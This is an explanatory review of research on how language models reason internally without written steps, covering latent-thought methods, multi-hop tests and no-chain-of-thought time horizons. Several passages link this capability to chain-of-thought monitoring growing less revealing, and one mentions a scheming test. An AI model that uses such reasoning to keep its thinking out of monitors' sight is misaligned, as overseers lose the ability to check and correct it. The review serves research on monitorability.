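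Interventions indicated that this model calculated step by step. Lin and colleagues changed the starting numbers in two ways, one that altered an intermediate result and one that left it the same. When the result stayed the same, the effect of patching faded once the model had computed it, as expected if later steps use only that result. When they blocked each token from attending to anything before its own step, the model lost its ability entirely.

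The model trained on shuffled premises became less accurate as the number of steps rose. In one example from Lin and colleagues, *a* = 4 + 6, *d* = *a* + 5 and *c* = 1 + *d*. The model can add 4, 6, 5 and 1 in any order and get 16 without working out *a* or *d*. In another, *a* = 1 + 4, *d* = 5 − *a* and *c* = 1 + *d*. Adding the numbers gives 11, but the answer is 1, because the minus sign applies to everything inside *a*. A minus sign directly in front of a number doesn't cause this problem, because the sign and the number appear together. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in leading language models of early 2025 when they answered without written steps.

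A likely reason the results differ is that a model can solve many of the arithmetic problems by adding up the visible numbers, while the trees offer no equally easy shortcut. If so, whether a model learns to reason depends on how well it can do on its training data without reasoning. Shuffling can't be the whole explanation, because Brinkmann and colleagues also shuffled their trees and still found a real search procedure, although they analysed it only on lists in one particular order.

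### Large language models

Pretrained language models are harder to study, because researchers don't control what they were trained on. In an experiment that Li and colleagues summarise, Yijiong Yu used linear probes to look for intermediate results. Yu could read them from models trained for implicit reasoning, but hardly at all from models that were only prompted to answer directly. The failure to find them in the prompted models is weaker evidence than the success in the trained ones, since a model might store a result in a form that a linear probe misses. Finding them in the trained models doesn't show that those models use them, for the reason that Ye and colleagues' memorising model illustrates.

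Kudo and colleagues combined probes with interventions and found that models had settled the answers to simple subproblems before they began to write a chain of thought, but worked out complex multi-step problems while writing it. A written chain can therefore record a calculation the model has already finished or one it is still doing.

### Do continuous thoughts carry the reasoning?

Hao and colleagues suggested that Coconut's thoughts hold several search paths at once, which is at least possible in theory. In 2025, Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved that a transformer with only two layers can solve graph reachability, the problem of deciding whether a chain of links leads from one node to another. It needs $D$ continuous thoughts, where $D$ is the graph's diameter, the longest distance between connected nodes. Each thought blends the vectors of all the nodes reached so far, and the next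 thought adds all their neighbours at once.

The proof constructs weights that carry out this search, but a trained model may not have such weights, or may not rely on them if it has an easier way to reach the answer. Li and colleagues report that the construction closely resembles what training produces. But this resemblance is observed in hidden states, so, like a successful probe, it doesn't show that the model uses the search to reach its answer.

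In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (June 2026), Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues tested such observations against a GPT-2 control trained with Coconut's curriculum and pause tokens, which can't feed results back. On ProsQA, the control showed the same apparent breadth-first search as Coconut, with the probability of the right branch rising and the spread across branches falling. A Coconut variant that kept the feedback but sometimes jumped between curriculum stages showed the opposite trend. The pattern therefore seems to come from the curriculum. On GSM8K, correct intermediate results appeared under the logit lens more often in the pause-token control than in CODI, whose designers had treated such results as signs of reasoning.

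Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts when running the trained models:

| GPT-2 trained as | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Pause-token control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut doesn't need its continuous thoughts on ProsQA, the task that inspired the claim about search. It clearly needs them on GSM8K, but the drop in accuracy without them overstates how much. Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 scored 16.5% when trained on answers alone, which is higher than Coconut scores without its thoughts, so some of the drop must come from putting the model in an unfamiliar situation. The variant with mixed stages did better without thoughts, perhaps because its training included stages with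 written steps and it went back to writing them.

A second test gave the model a different problem and then restored hidden states from the original one, at chosen positions. The score compares how far the output is from the original with and without the restored states, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

$$\text{IE} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

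A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. On ProsQA, restoring the question brought back the original output, but restoring the thoughts had no effect. On GSM8K, restoring all the thoughts together produced the strongest recovery in both Coconut and CODI.

Aswal and colleagues nevertheless reject a simple division into used and unused thoughts. When they greatly amplified the directions to which the model's error was most sensitive, Coconut's answers on ProsQA changed more often than when they amplified random directions. But the amplification was many times stronger than normal, so the result shows only that the thoughts can affect the answer, not that they usually do.

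In February 2026, a separate group, Li, Bai and colleagues, tested the effect of individual latent thoughts in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*. They used Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, each with six thoughts. They replaced one thought at a time with zeros and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, it changed in 10% to 20% of cases or more for several models, and on CommonsenseQA mostly in under 10%. Some thoughts mattered much more than others. Answers changed more often in Coconut than in CODI, and less often in stronger base models.

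They also measured how changing one thought affected the output the model would give after each later thought. In written reasoning, each step mainly influenced the next. In the latent models, influence often skipped steps, so six thoughts are not equivalent to six consecutive lines of a solution. In Coconut, influence frequently went directly from an early thought to the last.

Evidence from the same study is ambiguous on whether thoughts keep alternatives open. Li, Bai and colleagues took yes-or-no questions on which a model's answer varied between runs and measured the support for the less favoured answer after each thought. They found little support for it from the start when they scored the two answers in the model's usual format, but considerable support until the last thought when they read the hidden state through a separate prompt. Even if a model is undecided between yes and no,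 it is not necessarily following two lines of reasoning.

Also in June, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reached the most favourable conclusion in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They studied Coconut and CODI on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that a linear map could largely reconstruct the hidden states of written reasoning steps from the latent thoughts. They call the thoughts faithful encodings of the reasoning, and the early ones "causal hubs".

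The interventions by Chang and colleagues support a weaker conclusion. Removing all the latent thoughts changed only 10.7% of answers, and keeping just the first reduced this to 8.7%. Small edits to an early thought changed 21.5% or 24.1% of answers, depending on the method, but both methods pushed the thought towards an answer, so these figures measure how easily the model can be steered. Transplanting all the thoughts from one problem into another changed the answer in 2.5% of cases, compared with 95.0% for a written chain. Chang and colleagues stress that the latent transplants moved the model towards the other problem's answer 48.3% of the time, but that is about chance if the alternative is moving away from it.

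They also used their findings to adjust thoughts while the models ran, which raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The largest gain, on GSM8K, is about 24 problems out of 1,319. It came from an edit that follows the gradient towards the correct answer. Unless the method estimates that direction without knowing the answer, the gain is weak evidence about the model's own reasoning.

The disagreement over readable thoughts comes mainly from different controls. Chang and colleagues compared thoughts with written steps, whereas Aswal and colleagues compared them with a model that had no feedback and found similar patterns there. Different measures can't explain the disagreement over how much the thoughts matter, because Coconut's 28-point fall on GSM8K means that at least 28% of its answers changed, far more than Chang and colleagues' 10.7%.

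Model size probably explains much of it. Li, Bai and colleagues found fewer changed answers in stronger base models under a single protocol, and Hao and colleagues gained less from continuous thoughts on larger models. Larger models can apparently do more of the computation in their ordinary layers and need the thoughts less. But the studies also trained their models differently, and nobody has yet varied size alone across the whole range.

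For small models doing arithmetic, there is good evidence that the content of the thoughts matters. Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, took CODI and two related methods, SIM-CoT and CoLaR, on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama. They measured how much of the written reasoning's effect on the final tokens a set of thoughts $T$ could reproduce:

$$R(T) = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}(T)}{\text{KL}(\varnothing)}$$

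Here $\text{KL}(T)$ is the difference between the model's predictions after the thoughts and after the written text, and $\text{KL}(\varnothing)$ is the same difference with neither thoughts nor text. On GSM8K, CODI and SIM-CoT recovered most of the written text's effect and did better than random vectors or thoughts from a different question, but CoLaR failed this test. Seddik and Fard also tried feeding back hidden states in five open-weight models that had not been trained for it, on 23 other reasoning tasks. Those thoughts recovered little of the effect and did no better than thoughts from a different question.

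## Tests of what models can answer without writing steps

Outsiders can't read or alter the hidden states of most commercial models, but they can ask a question, forbid written steps and check the answer. The usual test is a two-hop question. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder, who is called the bridge entity, and then recall that his mother was Lula Mae Hardaway.

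In February 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues looked for each hop separately in the open-weight Llama 2 models. For the first hop, they applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and checked whether Stevie Wonder scored higher than when the phrase described somebody else. For the second, they shifted the hidden state to raise that score and checked whether the model's completion moved closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

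The evidence for the first hop was substantial and grew with model size. The evidence for the second hop was moderate on average and didn't grow with model size. Recalling the singer didn't reliably lead the model to use stored facts about him, although for some types of question there was evidence of both hops in more than 80% of prompts. Neither test measured whether the final answer was right.

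### Two ways to rule out shortcuts

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model reasoned in two hops. Suppose a model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, and that year's Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. But her name often appears near "United States" in text, so a model could answer correctly without using her birth year. It could also ignore her name and guess a country that comes up often.

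Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to block both shortcuts. They found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts. For their own dataset, SOCRATES, they kept a question only if its first and last entities never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They used these documents as a substitute for the models' training data, which most developers keep private. They also excluded questions that a model might get right without considering the first entity.

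They then scored each model only on questions for which it knew both separate facts. A model's "latent composability" is the share of these questions it answered correctly without writing the bridge entity. Among 41 models, the best scored over 80% when the bridge entity was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a certain university is. The best models scored about 6% when the bridge entity was a year, such as when asked who won a Nobel Prize in the year someone was born.

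Years link the facts in 6,975 of the dataset's 7,232 questions and countries in only 166, so an average over the whole set would be little more than the score for years. The high score for countries held up under a stricter check, in which Yang and colleagues used Google Search to look for the two entities together anywhere on the web. The models' hidden states also represented the bridge entity more often for the types of question the models answered well, as one would expect if they were using it.

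Models scored much higher when they wrote out their steps, and their scores then depended far less on the type of bridge entity. Writing steps also helped larger models more, whereas latent composability, the ability to combine facts without written steps, improved only marginally with size.

Invented facts make such filtering unnecessary, because no document in the original training data could connect the two ends of a question. Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two of these facts, but they could combine one with a real fact.

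The success with mixed pairs shows conclusively that these models can reason over two hops internally, because neither memory nor association could have supplied the answers. The failure with invented pairs is harder to interpret. A model may store a fact from a short round of fine-tuning differently from one that appeared in many contexts during pretraining. In particular, a natural fact is more likely than an invented one to have the upper-layer copy that Wang and colleagues' small transformers needed for a second hop. SOCRATES is less conclusive because its documents are only a proxy for the training data, but it tests facts that models learned through ordinary pretraining.

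### Longer chains in newer models

By January 2026, the best models could answer many two-hop questions and some three-hop ones. A test from that month includes this question: on what day of the month was the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature born, if the year of the prize is 1900 plus the atomic number of lanthanum? Lanthanum is element 57, Albert Camus won in 1957, and he was born on 7 November. Gemini 3 Pro got this right without writing the steps.

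| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4, from 2023, managed 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-hop questions every model was at or near chance.

To keep models from scoring well by guessing, the test's designer chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The same was true of the intermediate values. As a check, the designer tried Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model that should be reasonably good at guessing, and it did very badly on two-hop questions.

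Memorisation was unlikely because the questions join unrelated subjects, such as chemistry and literary prizes. The designer also left out phrases like "17th US president", which a model can treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. These precautions are less strict than searching billions of documents for each pair, but few texts are likely to connect lanthanum with Camus's birthday.

The Gemini 3 Pro scores raise a bigger doubt because users can't switch off the model's reasoning. To work around this, the designer wrote the start of the model's reply and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. If the model sometimes reasoned but the service didn't return the reasoning text, the scores are too high.

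The filler in the table is a count from 1 to 300 after the question. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. Like pause tokens, neither adds depth to the calculation. Gemini's accuracy on three-hop questions nearly doubled with filler, so a lack of layers can't have been why it missed the questions it got right only with filler.

Recall may have been the limiting factor. In another version of the test, the designer put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt, so the model only had to look up each link. With the question and tables repeated, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and over 75% of the four-hop questions. Matching entries in a table is simpler than remembering them, but the result shows that one pass through the model can perform four dependent steps.

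In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao expected models to keep struggling to combine facts without written steps. Two questions he posed then show the difference between parallel and sequential work. One asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. A model can recall 92 and 76 in parallel and then add them. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

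The other question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model needs the sum, 82, before it can identify the element, lead. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, and Opus 4.5 never succeeded. On a larger set of similar questions, Gemini's accuracy fell from 89.0% when it only had to give the sum to 36.0% when it had to name the element, and Opus 4.5's fell from 85.7% to 7.3%.

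When the designer restricted the two-hop questions to better-known facts, Claude Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, so the original gap between them was not purely a difference in reasoning. The designer's tentative explanation is that Gemini has a much better memory for obscure prizewinners. Progress was also uneven within one company's models, since Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5.

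### Converting difficulty into time

Two-hop questions become uninformative once models answer nearly all of them, so recent tests measure how hard a problem a model can solve without written steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published one such measurement in December 2026 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

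凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the institute's findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a student with strong competition skills about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes. Developers often have one model read another's reasoning text to catch misbehaviour, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains, so this check can reveal less as models do more without writing.

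The 40 minutes describe the problem, not the model, which answers at once. Converting difficulty to time usually takes three steps. Researchers estimate how long each problem would take a person, record which ones the model gets right, and fit a curve that falls from easy problems to hard ones. A logistic curve of this kind can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of solving a problem that takes a person time $t$, and $k$ sets how steeply that chance falls. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon.

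The human times are often the least reliable part of these measurements. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long the median AIME participant would need for each problem. He thought the estimates looked roughly reasonable but would have preferred times from real people. Using these estimates, he found that Opus 4.5's time horizon without a chain of thought was 3.5 minutes and that the horizon of leading models was doubling every nine months. The press account also describes AISI's figures of 40 and 6 minutes as estimates.

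Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks in areas including mathematics, coding, knowledge and tool use. GPT-5.5's time horizon without chain of thought was about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

This scale did not work for GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports its results on 37 benchmarks from the suite, run in September 2026. Astra got at least 98% on ten of them, and the suite has too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted curve put the 50% horizon at two and a half hours but the 80% horizon at one minute. The curve is so shallow ($k = 0.276$) that it barely separates easy problems from hard ones.

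The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes. Overall, they judge that the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, and note that AISI had estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

That assumption is reasonable, since it would be very surprising if a model could do a day's work without writing steps. But the result depends on how many imaginary benchmarks are added. With one at two hours, the median estimate is 1.1 hours, and with twenty it is 16 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's accuracy hardly varies gives 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it excludes the tasks that Astra does best. The interval for GPT-5.5 was also wide, from under a minute to about an hour.

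Raw scores are more reliable evidence of improvement, because they need no estimates of human time:

| Benchmark, no written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a chain of links | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 64% | 89% |
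| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra followed chains of up to ten links without a mistake. It did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. The conditions weren't identical, because Astra was told to answer immediately without planning or checking, and it answered each question once while GPT-5.5 had eight tries. But differences in prompting seem unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%. Astra also used no hidden reasoning tokens, so it wasn't writing out steps that users couldn't see.

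Filler helped Astra too. Counting to 500 after the question raised its score by about 12 points in competition mathematics and by under 4 on GPQA Diamond. But on a numerical test of strategic scheming, even counting to ten lowered its score by 14 points.

Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that horizons without written steps could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even the low end of their range for Astra, 8 minutes, is ahead of that schedule.

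### Perplexity and looped layers

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that lower perplexity in the base model and some changes of architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing steps. The base model is the model after pretraining, before any further training to follow instructions or solve problems.

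Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options each time. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models on this measure, because most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict.

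Lower perplexity is plausibly linked to implicit reasoning. During pretraining, an ordinary model has one forward pass to predict each token, and people rarely write out every step of their thinking. If an article mentions the singer of "Superstition" and then gives his mother's name, a model that can internally identify the singer and recall his mother will predict the name better than one that can't. Training for lower perplexity therefore rewards implicit reasoning, along with anything else that improves prediction, such as knowing more facts.

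draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two go together across models. A correlation of this kind can't show that perplexity itself is the cause, because developers usually lower it by using bigger models and more data. It also sits awkwardly with the finding by Yang and colleagues that size brought only marginal gains in 2024. Perhaps the models of that time were too weak for the trend to show, or perhaps recalling facts in sequence improves more slowly than mathematics does.

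Looping, or layer recurrence, is one of the architectural changes that might matter. In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used this design in Astra. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes that the article likened OpenAI's approach to that of Geiping and colleagues, who built Huginn.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said that OpenAI had limited how far Astra uses the looped design. They disputed the report's significance more than its substance, and their reply implies that Astra does loop to some extent. How many layers it repeats, and how often, matters because a few extra passes would add far less depth than Huginn's 32 loops.

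A looped model can still write out its steps, but it may need fewer of them for the same problem. Astra's largest gains over GPT-5.5 include tasks with many dependent steps, such as causal reasoning and following chains of links, where extra depth should help. But Astra gained only six points on Sudoku, which also involves long chains of deduction. A better base model could have produced much of the improvement without any loops. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a version of Astra trained in the same way but with each layer used once.
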